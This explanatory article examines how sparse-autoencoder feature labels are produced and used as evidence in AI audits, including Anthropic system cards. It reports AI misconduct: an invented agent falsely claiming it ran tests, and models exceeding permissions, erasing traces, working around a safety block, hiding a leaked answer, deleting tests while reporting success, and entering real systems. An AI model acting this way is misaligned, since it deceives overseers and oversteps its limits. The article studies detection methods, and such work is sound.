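# Feature labels as evidence in AI model audits: where they come from and how they are checked

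## What is a feature label, and what can an audit claim from one?

A feature label is a short description in ordinary words, such as "deception" or "Golden Gate Bridge", that a person or a language model attaches to one component of a language model's internal activity. Researchers in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside language models, now produce from about sixteen thousand to tens of millions of such components for a single layer of a model, and labels make them searchable. Labels have also begun to serve as evidence in reports on whether a model concealed something or knew that it was breaking a rule. Whether a label can support such a conclusion depends on what the component is, how the label was chosen, and what exactly the label means.

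### Activations, and the trouble with neurons

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes each token through a stack of layers. At every layer, the model computes a long list of numbers for the token, called its activations. The activations must encode any information the model has extracted from the text so far, such as its language or whether it is a question, but nothing in the list indicates what the numbers mean.

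A neuron is the unit in a model that produces a single number. Early researchers found some neurons that responded to one recognisable thing, but many others responded to several apparently unrelated things, a property called polysemanticity. Reading a model one neuron at a time therefore mixes several concepts together. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, gives the usual explanation, the superposition hypothesis. According to this hypothesis, a model has more concepts to represent than it has neurons, so it represents each concept as a direction, meaning a particular pattern across many neurons, and lets the patterns overlap. The overlap does little harm as long as only a few concepts are present at once. The survey calls this a hypothesis because neurons can be polysemantic even when there are enough of them to represent each concept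 separately.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small separate network that researchers train to undo the mixing. It takes the activations x from one place in the model and rewrites them as a combination of a few components drawn from a very large set. The first half, the encoder, computes

f = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

Here W_enc is a table of learned weights with one row per component, b_enc is a list of learned offsets, and ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. The result f is much longer than x and consists almost entirely of zeros. Each position in f is a feature, and the number in that position is how strongly the feature is active on the token. The second half, the decoder, tries to rebuild the original activations:

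x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

Each column of W_dec is one feature's decoder direction, the pattern that the feature adds to the rebuilt activations whenever it is active. The full set of features a trained SAE has learned is its dictionary.

Training adjusts all these weights to make a single quantity, the loss, as small as possible. In its standard form, with every decoder column held to length one, the loss is

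‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ f_i

The left-hand term measures the reconstruction error. The right-hand term adds up the activity of all the features, which penalises using many of them, and λ sets how heavily this penalty counts relative to the error.

To see what the penalty does, suppose each activation has only two numbers, there are no offsets, and the dictionary holds three features, A, B and C, with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The SAE can rebuild the activation (1.2, 1.6) perfectly from 1.2 of A plus 1.6 of B, or from 2 of C alone. The total activity is 2.8 with A and B but 2 with C, so the loss is lower with C. If that pattern is common in the training data, giving it its own feature lowers the loss. Raising λ leads to fewer and weaker active features, but a worse reconstruction.

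The method reached commercial models in 2024, when Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained three SAEs on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a model from the AI company Anthropic. The largest SAE had about 34 million features. Fewer than 300 features were active on an average token, and the reconstructions captured at least 65% of the variation in the activations, so the features missed up to 35% of it. When the team compared random samples of 50 features and 50 neurons by hand, the neurons were markedly harder to interpret.

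### From numbers to names

Training produces a list of numbered features without labels, and someone has to work out afterwards what each might stand for. Feature 31,164,353 in the largest of those dictionaries is a well-known example. Its top-activating examples, the text passages on which it is most strongly active, were essentially all references to the Golden Gate Bridge. Templeton and colleagues also tried steering, which means adding or removing a feature's direction in the model's activations to see how behaviour changes. When they held the feature at ten times its highest observed value, the model began to describe itself as the bridge, so a quite different test supported the same label.

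*DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) points out that dictionaries commonly hold between 16,384 and 262,144 features, far too many to inspect by hand. Researchers therefore give the examples to a language model, the explainer, which writes the label. Another language model, the scorer, judges how well the label predicts where the feature is active. Neither the label nor the score can be checked against a correct description of the feature, because none exists.

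A label is therefore a hypothesis. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, treats every feature description as one. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) does the same, and says that researchers have commonly mistaken such hypotheses for conclusions. It describes an experiment by Bolukbasi and colleagues on BERT, an older language model, in which people gave the same direction very different meanings depending on which collection of text the examples came from, though each meaning fitted the examples they had seen.

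The word "feature" is used in two senses. Barez and colleagues define a feature as a structure whose activity both predicts a concept and has a causal bearing on it. On that definition, calling something a deception feature already asserts that its activity predicts deception and has a causal bearing on it. In the plainer sense, a feature is one component of one dictionary, identified by model, layer, dictionary and index number, and it may stand for nothing a person would recognise. Some researchers call this a "latent" to avoid the confusion. The plainer sense is safer for an audit because the auditor still has to show what the feature means.

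### Four claims in one sentence

Suppose a feature carries the label "deception", and a report calls it "a deception feature". That phrase can make at least four claims:

- The topic claim: the feature is active on text about deception.
- The conduct claim: the feature is active when the model itself deceives.
- The cause claim: the feature helps to cause the deception.
- The knowledge claim: the feature's activity shows that the model knows it is deceiving.

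An invented transcript shows why nobody should slide from one to the next, which is easy to do. A user asks an AI agent to summarise a news story about a swindler and then to run a program's twelve tests. In its private working notes, the agent writes, "Tests are slow. The user won't check." It then replies, "The man deceived his investors for nine years with forged bank letters. I ran all twelve tests and they passed." The computer's log shows that the agent ran none of the tests.

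Now suppose the feature labelled "deception" is strongly active on "deceived" and "forged", but at zero throughout the sentence about the tests. The topic claim is true, and an explainer given a hundred such news stories would have been right to write "deception". The conduct claim is false because the feature was inactive during the only lie in the transcript. The cause claim is also false, because the agent tells the same lie when an investigator reruns the exchange with the feature held at zero throughout. The knowledge claim fails too. The agent's notes are decent evidence that it knew the tests had not run, but the feature's activity shows nothing about what the agent knew, since the feature was active during an honest summary and inactive during the lie.

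Templeton and colleagues found features for lying and power-seeking but warned against reading much into them, because a model can represent lies without telling any. They noted that a model might also use a feature for harmful AI when explaining that its training has made it harmless. Similarly, a deception feature could be active while a model declines to deceive someone.

Each claim needs different evidence, and Lamsiyah and colleagues describe what counts as strong or weak evidence for several of them. The topic claim describes what a feature responds to. A few hand-picked examples are weak support for it, correct predictions on unseen text are better, and tests that include near misses are best. For "deception", near misses might be honest mistakes, fiction or surprise parties. The conduct claim is a diagnosis, so it needs fresh cases in which the model did and did not deceive, and a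 comparison with a simpler way of telling those cases apart.

Showing that a feature causes a behavior requires an intervention, but it is easy to infer too much from steering results. Setting a secrecy feature in Claude 3 Sonnet to five times its observed maximum led the model to plan a lie to the user. This shows what the feature can do at that strength, but it doesn't show that the feature plays the same role when the model lies without steering. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe a case in which an edit changed a model's answer through a pathway the model did not use without the edit. Interventions can also miss a real cause. If a model has two pathways to the same lie, removing a feature that contributes to one of them may change nothing.

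Early results on actual deception are mixed. In *The Secret Agenda*, DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (2025) had models play a game that rewards lying. Features with machine-written deception labels mostly did not activate during the lies, and turning them down did not stop the lying. *Transcoders for Investigating Deception in Language Models* (2026) used transcoders, relatives of the SAE that learn to approximate a model component's output from its input. Steering the "secrets/confidentiality" and "Obscuring information" features together shifted deceptive behaviour in both directions by more than steering the control pairs did. This is evidence for the cause claim about those two features, but not about other features with similar labels.

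The knowledge claim is the hardest, and the grading by Lamsiyah and colleagues does not include it. It is hard partly because researchers disagree about whether deception involves belief. One definition that DeLeeuw and colleagues review requires a deceiver to intentionally communicate something it does not believe. Their own working definition requires only behaviour that can mislead. An auditor who uses the behavioural definition can properly conclude that a model deceived someone without establishing anything about what the model knew.

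### What an audit adds

Auditing has an established vocabulary. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) wrote its *Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2026) for companies' internal procedures, but the order of steps also works well for AI models. Auditors gather relevant, verifiable evidence, compare it with stated criteria to reach findings, and weigh all the findings against the audit's objectives to reach a conclusion. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside scrutiny of the leading AI developers, reserves the term "frontier AI auditing" for work by third parties with access to non-public information, while ISO also counts an organisation's examination of itself as an audit.

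A model audit is a structured examination, by the developer or an outsider, of how a particular model behaves or is disposed to behave. An audit conclusion is a claim the auditor makes about the model's conduct or dispositions, such as "the model did not knowingly mislead users in these tests". Auditors can already use labelled features as a tool. In *AuditBench* (2026), a set of models with hidden behaviours for testing audit methods, an automated auditor can look up a model's active features and their labels.

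Audit evidence must be verifiable, and labels make this harder. Anyone with the model and the dictionary can check the statement "Feature 4127 was active on these nine tokens" by recomputing the activations. The statement "The model's deception feature was active" adds the interpretation that the feature represents deception, which recomputing the activations doesn't check.

If the interpretation is wrong, the audit can report a problem that doesn't exist or miss one that does. For example, a feature labelled "deception" might really track confidentiality. When a customer-service model openly tells a user that it isn't allowed to share a pricing formula, the feature is active and the audit wrongly reports concealment. Barez and colleagues list the general problem, legitimate reasoning that looks suspicious, among the unsolved difficulties of monitoring a model's internals. In this case, the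 developer can at least reread the transcript and dispute the finding.

False reassurance is harder to catch, because it gives nobody a reason to look again. In the invented transcript above, an auditor who took the feature's inactivity as a sign of honesty would have cleared a model that was lying. The reverse labelling error has the same effect. Barez and colleagues imagine a safety team that picks the thousand features that seem most relevant to malice, finds that none of them contributes to deceptive behaviour, and declares the model safer. The features that do contribute have harmless-sounding descriptions, so the team never examines them.

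Some of this risk would remain even if the labels were perfect, because a dictionary may not contain a feature for everything the model can represent. Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough when asked, but in the largest dictionary, which had 34 million features, Templeton and colleagues found features for only about 60% of the boroughs.

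## How have model audits used feature labels?

Auditors first used labelled features to find transcripts and documents worth reading. More recently, developers have cited these features as evidence of what a model represented internally while it broke a rule, which is much harder to show.

### Features as leads

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether auditors could find a fault planted in a model. They taught the model about errors in reward models, the systems that score a language model's answers during training, and then trained it to exploit some of those errors. Four teams investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. Three had the model's weights and training data, and all three found the hidden objective. The fourth could only send the model messages and read its replies, and it failed.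 The successful teams used SAE features, behavioural attacks and searches of the training data. Access clearly mattered, but the result doesn't show how much the features contributed, let alone their labels. Still, the researchers could check the teams' answers against the objective they had planted, whereas auditors of a commercial model have no known answer to check against.

Later that year Anthropic used features in the system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, its published report on the new model's abilities and safety. Its researchers compared feature activity early and late in post-training, the stage that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant. They interpreted some of the features that had grown most on alignment tests as representing fake or suspicious content. When they suppressed such features, the model misbehaved more often in some tests. The researchers used the labels to help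 choose which features to suppress, but what they found was a change in behaviour.

Choosing features by label can miss the ones that matter, because their descriptions may sound harmless. Barez and colleagues illustrate this with an imagined safety team. At OpenAI, Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, avoided this problem by ranking features before naming any. They had a model answer the same prompts repeatedly, paired bad answers with acceptable ones, and estimated how much each feature's direction had contributed to the difference.

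The direct way to measure a contribution is to reset the activity along one direction to its average and see how much less likely the answer becomes. Their dictionaries typically hold about two million features, so this would take far too many runs of the model. They used an approximation instead. For feature i at token t, it is

δ = −(g · d) × ((a − ā) · d)

Here d is the feature's decoder direction, a is the activation at that token, and ā is the average activation over many prompts. The gradient g describes how the loss on the answer changes with the activation, and a higher loss means the answer is less probable under the model. Suppose the activation lies 3 units above average along d, and each extra unit lowers the loss on the bad answer by 0.2. Then δ is 0.6, so resetting the activation along d to its average would raise the loss by about 0.6 and make the bad answer less likely. If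 δ is 0.1 for the acceptable answer, the difference is 0.5. The researchers averaged these differences over tokens and pairs and kept the hundred features with the largest averages. The approximation is poor where the gradient changes much between the average and the actual activation, so they also steered with each of the hundred features and had GPT-5 grade the results.

They tried the method on a model that had learned to give inaccurate health information and then misbehaved more broadly, and on a model that sometimes endorsed a user's beliefs when it should not have. The same feature ranked first in both cases. Amplifying it in a separate, well-behaved model increased misaligned behaviour by 53% and undesirable endorsement by 40%, more than any other feature they tested.

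Dupre la Tour and Mossing chose the label "provocative" only after that, and they published what it was based on. The output tokens most closely associated with the feature included "outrage", "screaming" and "unacceptable". GPT-5 described the top-activating examples as long-form political argument, and the text the model wrote under steering as provocative and incendiary. Someone who had seen only the top-activating examples might reasonably have labelled the feature "political commentary", and an auditor looking for the cause of bad health advice would have passed over it.

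In one audit, deception features led researchers to a useful question but suggested the wrong answer. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) describes a test in which a software tool returned 492 for a calculation whose correct answer was 491, and the model told the user that the tool had returned 491. The initial analysis turned up features related to bugs and deception, so the researchers asked whether the model intended to deceive. They traced the computation with an attribution graph, a map of how features influence one another and the output. The model had already worked out 491 while reading the question, and this earlier result overrode the tool's. This explains the false report without an intention to deceive.

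Deception features were also active on the tokens after the false report. Anthropic concluded that the model had by then recognised the discrepancy and interpreted its own behaviour as misleading. Two other methods supported this conclusion. In one, the researchers had the model write the user's next message, and it produced replies such as "hmm, are you sure?" The attribution graph supports the account of what caused the false report, while the labels and these two methods together support the more tentative claim about what the model recognised afterwards. An auditor relying on the labels alone would probably have reported a deliberate lie.

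### Screening the training of Mythos Preview

Two months later, Anthropic screened a model's training on a scale it had not tried before. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview describes the procedure. It began with a list of concepts that included deception, unsafe behaviour, distress, awareness of being tested, and reward hacking (gaming a score instead of doing the task). For each concept, an automated system built contrastive pairs, which are texts that differ in whether the concept is present, and the researchers used the pairs to identify matching features. They added other features that had stood out when they studied individual transcripts.

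The researchers periodically sampled transcripts from post-training and recorded each feature's highest value in each one. They flagged a transcript if this maximum was in the 99th percentile relative to a calibration set, which is a set of transcripts used to establish what counts as high. Software built on Claude then grouped the flagged transcripts into clusters and removed those in which the feature was active for an uninteresting reason, such as the model reading about deception or writing a deceitful character. After another filter for notable or concerning behaviour, people read the most concerning clusters.

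A flag from this system means very little by itself. If the new transcripts resemble the calibration set, each feature will flag about 1% of them even when nothing is wrong. With 50 unrelated features, about 40% of transcripts would receive at least one flag. Real features overlap, so the true share would be lower, but Anthropic doesn't report how many features it monitored, how many transcripts it flagged or how many remained after filtering. A long transcript is also more likely than a short one to contain a high value.

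The features narrowed a very large amount of text to something people could read, which is useful even if the labels are not exactly right. It was mostly the software filters and human reviewers that separated the topic claim from the conduct claim. They judged whether a model was writing about manipulation or manipulating someone, which is usually clear from the transcript.

In one flagged episode, a feature labelled "strategic manipulation" was active while the model searched the file system for anything related to how its task would be scored. The transcript shows this search and the files the model eventually found, which specified the grading criteria. The label suggests a motive, but the transcript excerpt that Anthropic describes would also fit a model trying to find out what the task required. Either way, the feature helped find an episode that the people running the training would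 want to know about.

Anthropic put more weight on a label in another episode. The model had to make a code change that involved deleting files, but a bug in the training task had left it without the deletion tool. It emptied the files instead, which produced a valid solution. A feature labelled "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing" was active while it considered this. Anthropic worried that rewarding the episode would teach the model to ignore a restriction that it "internally represents as morally wrong". The label is the only evidence in the published account for that description of the model's attitude. If the feature actually represented dishonesty, apologies or workarounds in general, Anthropic would have to restate or drop the concern.

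### Two cover-ups

Anthropic also used features to examine a few episodes from internal use in which early versions of Mythos Preview broke a rule and then hid the violation. It compared the features with text from an activation verbalizer, a version of the model trained to describe individual activations in words. Anthropic warns that verbalizers can invent details, but treats a concept as well supported if it appears repeatedly, especially across several tokens.

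In one episode, the model needed to edit files it had no permission to change. After a long search, it found a way to run code with privileges it was not supposed to have, and described the approach as "sneaky". It designed the code to disable itself after running, and wrote in a comment that this would keep later comparisons between files clean. Features associated with malware and backdoors were active while it composed the plan. During the clean-up, a "strategic manipulation" feature was active, and the verbalizer produced the phrase "cleanup to avoid detection".

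The transcript alone shows that the model exceeded its permissions and removed the traces. It doesn't show why, and Anthropic acknowledges that the model may have removed them to be tidy. The conclusion that the model meant to avoid detection therefore rests on the feature labels and the verbalizer text. The malware features are weaker evidence of that intent than they may seem. Code that obtains forbidden privileges resembles malware whatever its author intends, so a feature that responds to the topic of malware should be active on it.

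In the other episode, the model had instructions not to read certain database records, which contained the answer to its task. While fixing an unrelated problem, it wrote a search that was too broad, and the answer appeared in the results. The model submitted the leaked figure without disclosing where it came from. It also widened the uncertainty range around the figure, reasoning in writing that the range should look "tight but not implausibly tight".

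Features for avoiding suspicion and strategic manipulation were active at that point, but they added little because the model had written down what it was doing. No concerning features had been active when the model wrote the search, which suggested to Anthropic that the search was a genuine accident. When the model argued that its actions were unintentional, features labelled "theft rationalization" and "just following orders" were active, which Anthropic took as evidence that the model regarded its own explanation as somewhat disingenuous.

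That last conclusion seems to me the weakest in the account.

Anthropic interpreted the search as an accident, which would make the model's explanation true. A feature that responds to excuses would be active on a sincere excuse as well as a false one.

The table sets out the evidence that Anthropic published for its main conclusions, including one about deleted tests that comes up again below.

| Conclusion | Transcript | Labelled features | Verbalizer text |
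|---|---|---|---|
| The model searched for grading files | Shows it directly | Flagged the episode | None cited |
| It exceeded its permissions | Shows it directly | Consistent | Consistent |
| It erased traces to avoid detection | Ambiguous | Support it | Supports it |
| It first saw the answer by accident | Consistent | No concerning features active | None cited |
| It disguised its knowledge of the answer | Shows it in the model's own reasoning | Consistent | Consistent |
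| It thought its excuse disingenuous | No direct support | Main evidence | Supports it |
| It thought about a grader while deleting tests | Never mentions grading | No grader feature found | Main evidence |

Anthropic states its conclusions more confidently in its summary than in its detailed account. The summary describes three cover-ups and concludes from the features that the early versions "were aware their actions were deceptive", even where their words left this unclear. In one, a safety system had blocked a risky permission setting. The detailed section describes what appears to be the same episode. Features for policy violation and secrecy were active while the model wrote a workaround, but the verbalizer text suggested that the model considered the workaround legitimate. Anthropic concluded there that the features tracked the circumvention but did not show that the model "thinks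 circumvention is wrong", a qualification missing from the summary.

A comparison with innocent cases would help settle these questions. Professional security testers have permission to write code that gets round restrictions, and a model helping them might activate the same features. If it activated them just as strongly, their activity would be evidence that the model recognised the kind of work it was doing, but not evidence of guilt. Anthropic made such a comparison for emotion vectors, which are directions it built by contrasting stories about different emotions. It compared their activity before destructive actions with their activity in similar transcripts where the model paused to think. It reports no equivalent comparison for the rule-breaking and concealment features. It did steer with some of the features it expected to matter, but the effects were complicated, and amplifying a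 feature for a forbidden action often suppressed the action.

### When no feature is active

Anthropic has also drawn conclusions from features that were not active. It took the absence of concerning features as a sign that the overly broad database search was an accident. In another case, Opus 4.6 refused to help make safety tests more realistic, giving the odd reason that this would undermine them, and the researchers wondered whether that reason was a cover story. Features for harmful and deceptive requests were already active on the user's message, but no new features for concealment or false excuses became active when the model gave its reason, which Anthropic counted as evidence against a cover story.

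Mythos Preview deleted a test file despite instructions not to modify test files, then reported success without mentioning the deletion. Verbalizer text referred to a grader on about 10% of the tokens, although the model never mentioned grading in its own words. The researchers found a feature for self-aware rule-breaking but none for awareness of a grader. Anthropic trusted the verbalizer and did not treat the missing feature as evidence that the model was unaware of a grader. It suggested that the dictionary might be too small to contain that feature.

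That explanation is plausible, since Templeton and colleagues found no features for some London boroughs. But it could also apply to the accident and the cover story. Before treating the lack of a relevant active feature as evidence of innocence, an auditor has to show that the dictionary contains a suitable feature and that this feature is reliably active in known cases of guilt. Anthropic does not report such a test for either case.

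Anthropic based the card's most prominent figure about hidden awareness on verbalizer text rather than labelled features. It estimated that the model privately considered the possibility of a test in about 29% of transcripts from its main behavioural test suite. Results from a separate probe, a direction built from contrasting prompts, agreed only weakly with the verbalizer's, so the researchers chose their illustrative examples from transcripts that both methods had flagged. The verbalizer output indicated such awareness in only seven of about 2,700 turns from ordinary internal coding sessions, which suggests that the method was not simply flagging it everywhere.

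### What a reader can check

For the features it highlights, Anthropic shows top-activating examples and the output tokens each feature most promotes. It also discloses that the SAE reads a layer about two thirds of the way through the model and was trained on a snapshot from post-training, though Anthropic ran the analyses on several early versions. At least one figure seems to identify its feature by number, since *White-Box Interpretability*, an outside summary of the card, lists the guilt feature as number 96697. Readers can't use that number without access to the dictionary and the model.

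The examples and tokens let a reader judge whether a label is a reasonable first guess. They are the kind of material from which people usually write labels, however, so agreement with them is a low bar. In its account of the white-box work, Anthropic does not report:

- who or what wrote each label, and from which examples
- any score for how well a label predicts activity on unseen text
- how well the chosen features separated the contrastive pairs
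- the size of the dictionary, or how accurately it reconstructs the model's activations
- how often each feature is active in harmless transcripts

The Opus 4.6 card reports that Anthropic checked whether reconstruction error and sparsity stayed stable across snapshots, and that one class of test-awareness features was active for genuine reasons in about one in every 1,000 reinforcement learning transcripts. Dupre la Tour and Mossing disclose more about a single label, showing separately what the examples, the output tokens and the steered text suggested. None of these publications includes a held-out score for a label that its argument depends on.

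### Changes since June 2026

Anthropic stated its claims about awareness more plainly in June. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two configurations of one model, reports in its summary that interpretability indicates the model "is aware that these actions are transgressive" when it acts recklessly or destructively. For Mythos Preview, the corresponding finding in the detailed section had been "some degree of awareness". The June card also has a section on automated monitoring of internal activations, so by then the screening was part of more than one audit.

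Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published on September 1, gives this kind of evidence less prominence. Its summary of the alignment findings relies on behavioural tests, monitoring of internal use and an incident during outside testing, and includes no finding from interpretability. The white-box analyses appear in a chapter on how reliable the alignment assessment is.

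The clearest change came in September, when Anthropic published an assessment of four harmful incidents in which Claude models had entered outside companies' systems during security exercises. The exercises were supposed to be cut off from the internet, but a configuration error had left them connected. Mythos 5 kept writing that its surroundings were simulated despite strong evidence that they were real. Anthropic had at first largely accepted such statements, but now wrote that it should not have made strong claims about the model's beliefs based on them alone. The best argument for looking inside a model is that what it writes about its beliefs can be wrong or incomplete.

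This time, the researchers mostly used two tools other than labelled SAE features. Natural language autoencoders write a paragraph describing an activation, and the template lens measures how closely an activation resembles those that usually precede a given word. Of 234 actions in which Mythos 5 explicitly referred to a simulation, 44 had autoencoder descriptions indicating that the environment was real, although the surrounding text had no such language. The template lens found words of uncertainty at 11.6% of token positions where the model called the environment simulated, compared with 8.2% in matched passages.

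Anthropic called these results inconclusive on their own and only weakly suggestive of a gap between the model's statements and its internal state. Some descriptions included the phrase "building a justification for continuing", but Anthropic noted that this might simply describe the text, since the model was writing an argument that its environment was simulated. For another model in the same investigation, the researchers checked answers where the model had agreed to stop and found no reliable signs of similar rationalisation. Looking for an innocent explanation and using a comparison group would also have been useful for the concealment features in Mythos Preview.

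The researchers said they relied most on the model's written reasoning and its answers to follow-up questions, because they had the most experience interpreting these. They were less certain about interpretability and about experiments that reran edited transcripts. The reruns still produced some of the most informative results. Stronger hints that the internet was real made Mythos 5 more likely to acknowledge that it might be, but did not significantly change what it did.

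### How much the risk reports depend on it

Anthropic's formal judgment about risk is in a separate document, the *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), published with the Mythos Preview card. It puts the overall risk from the model's own misaligned actions at "very low, but higher than for previous models". Anthropic lists the evidence behind its view of the model's alignment: the alignment audit, internal use, monitoring of training, experience with earlier models and tests of covert abilities. Interpretability is part of the audit and isn't listed separately.

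Anthropic uses white-box work as supporting evidence in its discussion of earlier models. Its main argument is that those models could not reliably hide dangerous goals across so much use, so warning signs should have appeared, and none did. Anthropic adds that it is "further reassured" by the "limited amount" of interpretability work on recent models, but its main argument would hold even if every feature label behind that work were wrong.

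By September, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low, up from very low. It attributes the change to greater uncertainty after the security incidents, which it found by searching records of what its models had done.

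## How does a language model write a feature label?

Anthropic's system cards don't explain how its features got their labels, but other researchers have published their methods in detail. In the most common method, a language model called the explainer is given a few short passages on which the feature was active, but not the feature itself. The label is a guess at what those passages have in common.

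### The 2023 method for neurons

Researchers first developed this method for single neurons. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 describe the neurons of GPT-2 XL, a much smaller and older OpenAI model. They ran 60,000 random excerpts of 64 tokens through GPT-2 XL and kept, for each neuron, the five excerpts with the highest activations. GPT-4 received these excerpts as a list with one token per line, each followed by the neuron's activation, and wrote a short description of the neuron.

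OpenAI released descriptions and scores for all 307,200 neurons, and said that the vast majority scored poorly. More than 1,000 scored at least 0.8, but most of those neurons weren't very interesting. OpenAI also noted that the descriptions cover only the text that makes a neuron active, not what the neuron does next. For example, a neuron that is active on full stops might signal that the next word needs a capital letter, or it might count sentences. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) tested the descriptions and found high error rates even among the most confident ones, and little or no evidence that the neurons had the causal role the descriptions implied.

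### One feature from corpus to label

The research group EleutherAI adapted the procedure to SAEs in software now called delphi, originally sae-auto-interp. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) describes the procedure in enough detail to follow a single feature through it. One example is feature 209 in a dictionary of about 131,000 features for layer 8 of Google's Gemma 2 9B.

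The researchers first choose a corpus, in this case ten million tokens of web text. They run it through the model 256 tokens at a time and record where and how strongly each feature activates. A feature that never activates on the corpus can't get a label this way. In Gemma dictionaries of this size, about 15% of features never activated on the web text, compared with only 1% on a corpus closer to the training data.

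Next, the software picks 40 passages for the feature and crops each to 32 tokens. Paulo and colleagues expect such short passages to work badly for features that depend on longer text. The software then marks the active tokens with double angle brackets, as in "on the site as a <<buffer>> against English-dominated", and lists their activations after the passage.

The explainer, Llama 3.1 70B, receives the marked passages with a prompt and some worked examples. Under the prompt's instructions, it should write a short description of the patterns in the passages without listing several possible interpretations, and it need not mention uninformative examples. The software saves the last line of the reply as the label.

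A label depends heavily on which passages the software picks. The passages that activated feature 209 most strongly all contained "buffer" or a close relative, and the explainer used them to write a label about things that separate or protect. A random sample from the feature's whole range of activity also included "buff", "Buffy", "buffet", "rebuffs" and the goalkeeper Buffon, which suggests that the feature responds more to a string of letters than to a meaning. The label from that sample mentioned buffers, "buff" and "Buffy". A scorer using it correctly sorted 93% of test passages into active and inactive, compared with 74% using the first label.

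Wider sampling can also make a label worse. Given the passages that most strongly activated feature 293 in layer 32, the model wrote a label about food and leftovers, and the scorer using that label was right 89% of the time. Given passages from the whole range of activations, the model wrote a vague label about words near prepositions and articles, and the scorer was right 54% of the time, barely better than guessing.

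Labels made this way are cheap. Paulo and colleagues put the cost at $200 per million features. In July 2024, EleutherAI priced a million labels at $160 with GPT-4o mini and at $3,400, or about a third of a cent each, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It estimated that interpreting 1.5 million GPT-2 features would cost $1,300 with Llama 3.1 or $8,500 with Claude, compared with about $200,000 for earlier methods. Most of that saving came from cheaper scoring.

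In these tests, labels from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the more expensive explainer, did not score much higher than those from Llama, and both scored about as well as labels written by a person. Asking the explainer to reason step by step didn't help much either, and EleutherAI found that it tended to make labels vaguer.

The basic procedure has changed little since. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) uses 32-token passages centred on the token that activates the feature most strongly, rounds activations to a scale from 0 to 10, and has Gemini 3 Flash write the labels. It takes these passages from the test questions under study and the model's written reasoning, so its labels describe what each feature responds to in that material. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that labels are typically 10 to 20 tokens long.

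### Neuronpedia's recipes

Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing features and their labels, offers several versions of this procedure. They differ in what the explainer receives:

- Neuronpedia's *oai_token-act-pair* follows OpenAI's 2023 format, with each token paired with its activation.
- *np_token-act-pair-logits*, modified in May 2025, adds the output tokens that the feature most promotes. It also asks for a more concise label without openings such as "phrases related to".
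- *eleuther_acts_top20* is based on EleutherAI's format and, as its name indicates, uses the top 20 passages.
- *np_max-act-logits* supplies 24 tokens of text around the strongest token, that token by itself, and the ten output tokens that the feature most promotes. Neuronpedia designed it to imitate the method Anthropic used for its attribution graphs.
- *np_max-act* leaves out the output tokens and forces the explainer to be concise.
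- *np_acts-logits-general* supplies the same material as np_max-act-logits but gives fewer instructions, and is meant for more capable explainers.

These recipes produce very different labels. One label from the EleutherAI recipe is two sentences about the suffix "-ers", with "manufacturers", "lecturers" and "insurers" as examples. The np_max-act recipe has produced the one-word labels "many", "office" and "future". A label as short as "future" could refer to the future tense, to predictions or to the word itself, and a reader has to go back to the passages to find out which.

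The label also depends on which model is used as the explainer. Using np_max-act-logits on the same feature of Gemma 2 2B, Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote "con" and GPT-4.1 nano wrote "science/tech". The passage displayed with both labels describes a study population that was "non-consecutively included", so "con" probably refers to part of a word. Someone searching for features related to fraud could easily think it means a swindle.

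Neuronpedia's corpora are fairly small. For one Gemma 2 2B dictionary, Neuronpedia lists 36,864 passages of 128 tokens each, or about 4.7 million tokens, from a version of the Pile. The Pile is a collection of text from 2020, so it contains no transcripts of present-day AI agents. An auditor who applies a label based on it to an agent's transcript is extrapolating from how the feature behaves on other kinds of text.

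The software generally stores whatever the explainer writes. For one neuron in GPT-2 Small, the label on Neuronpedia is a statement that there isn't enough information to determine its behaviour. In another case, with np_acts-logits-general, the software accidentally saved the explainer's long reasoning as the label. The feature's strongest tokens included "Lookout", "locked", "time" and "DIAG". The explainer had to find a pattern and express it in 3 to 20 words, and it tried one abstraction after another, including "Specific Word + Expected Next Element", which would fit almost any text.

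### How a narrow feature becomes "deception"

Suppose a feature responds to hiding, for any reason. It is active when someone hides money, a present or a file, but not when someone lies without hiding anything. In one recipe, a language model receives the three passages from a corpus of web text that activate the feature most strongly, each cropped to 24 tokens, and writes a label of one or two words. The passages and numbers below are invented.

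| Passage | Activation | What the explainer sees |
|---|---|---|
| An executive hid the losses from shareholders | 9.4 | The passage |
| A husband hid the letters from his wife | 9.1 | The passage |
| An AI assistant tells a user that its instructions are hidden | 9.0 | Nothing, because the corpus has no such text |
| A daughter hid the guest list from her mother, whose surprise party comes up two sentences earlier | 8.8 | The passage without the party |
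| A web page hides the quiz answers until the reader clicks | 4.2 | Nothing, because the passage is not in the top three |
| A bird hides seeds for the winter | 3.9 | Nothing, because the passage is not in the top three |

The explainer's input describes three people hiding things from someone close to them or someone they work for. It might first generate "someone hiding something from another person", which is nearly right. If the label can have at most two words, "deception" is a sensible answer.

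Changing any of the four choices could have led to a better label. If the corpus had included conversations with AI assistants, the explainer would have seen an assistant openly telling a user that some information is off limits. A longer crop would have included the surprise party. Including weaker passages would have added the bird and the quiz, neither of which involves dishonesty. If the label could have been ten words longer, the explainer could have kept its first description.

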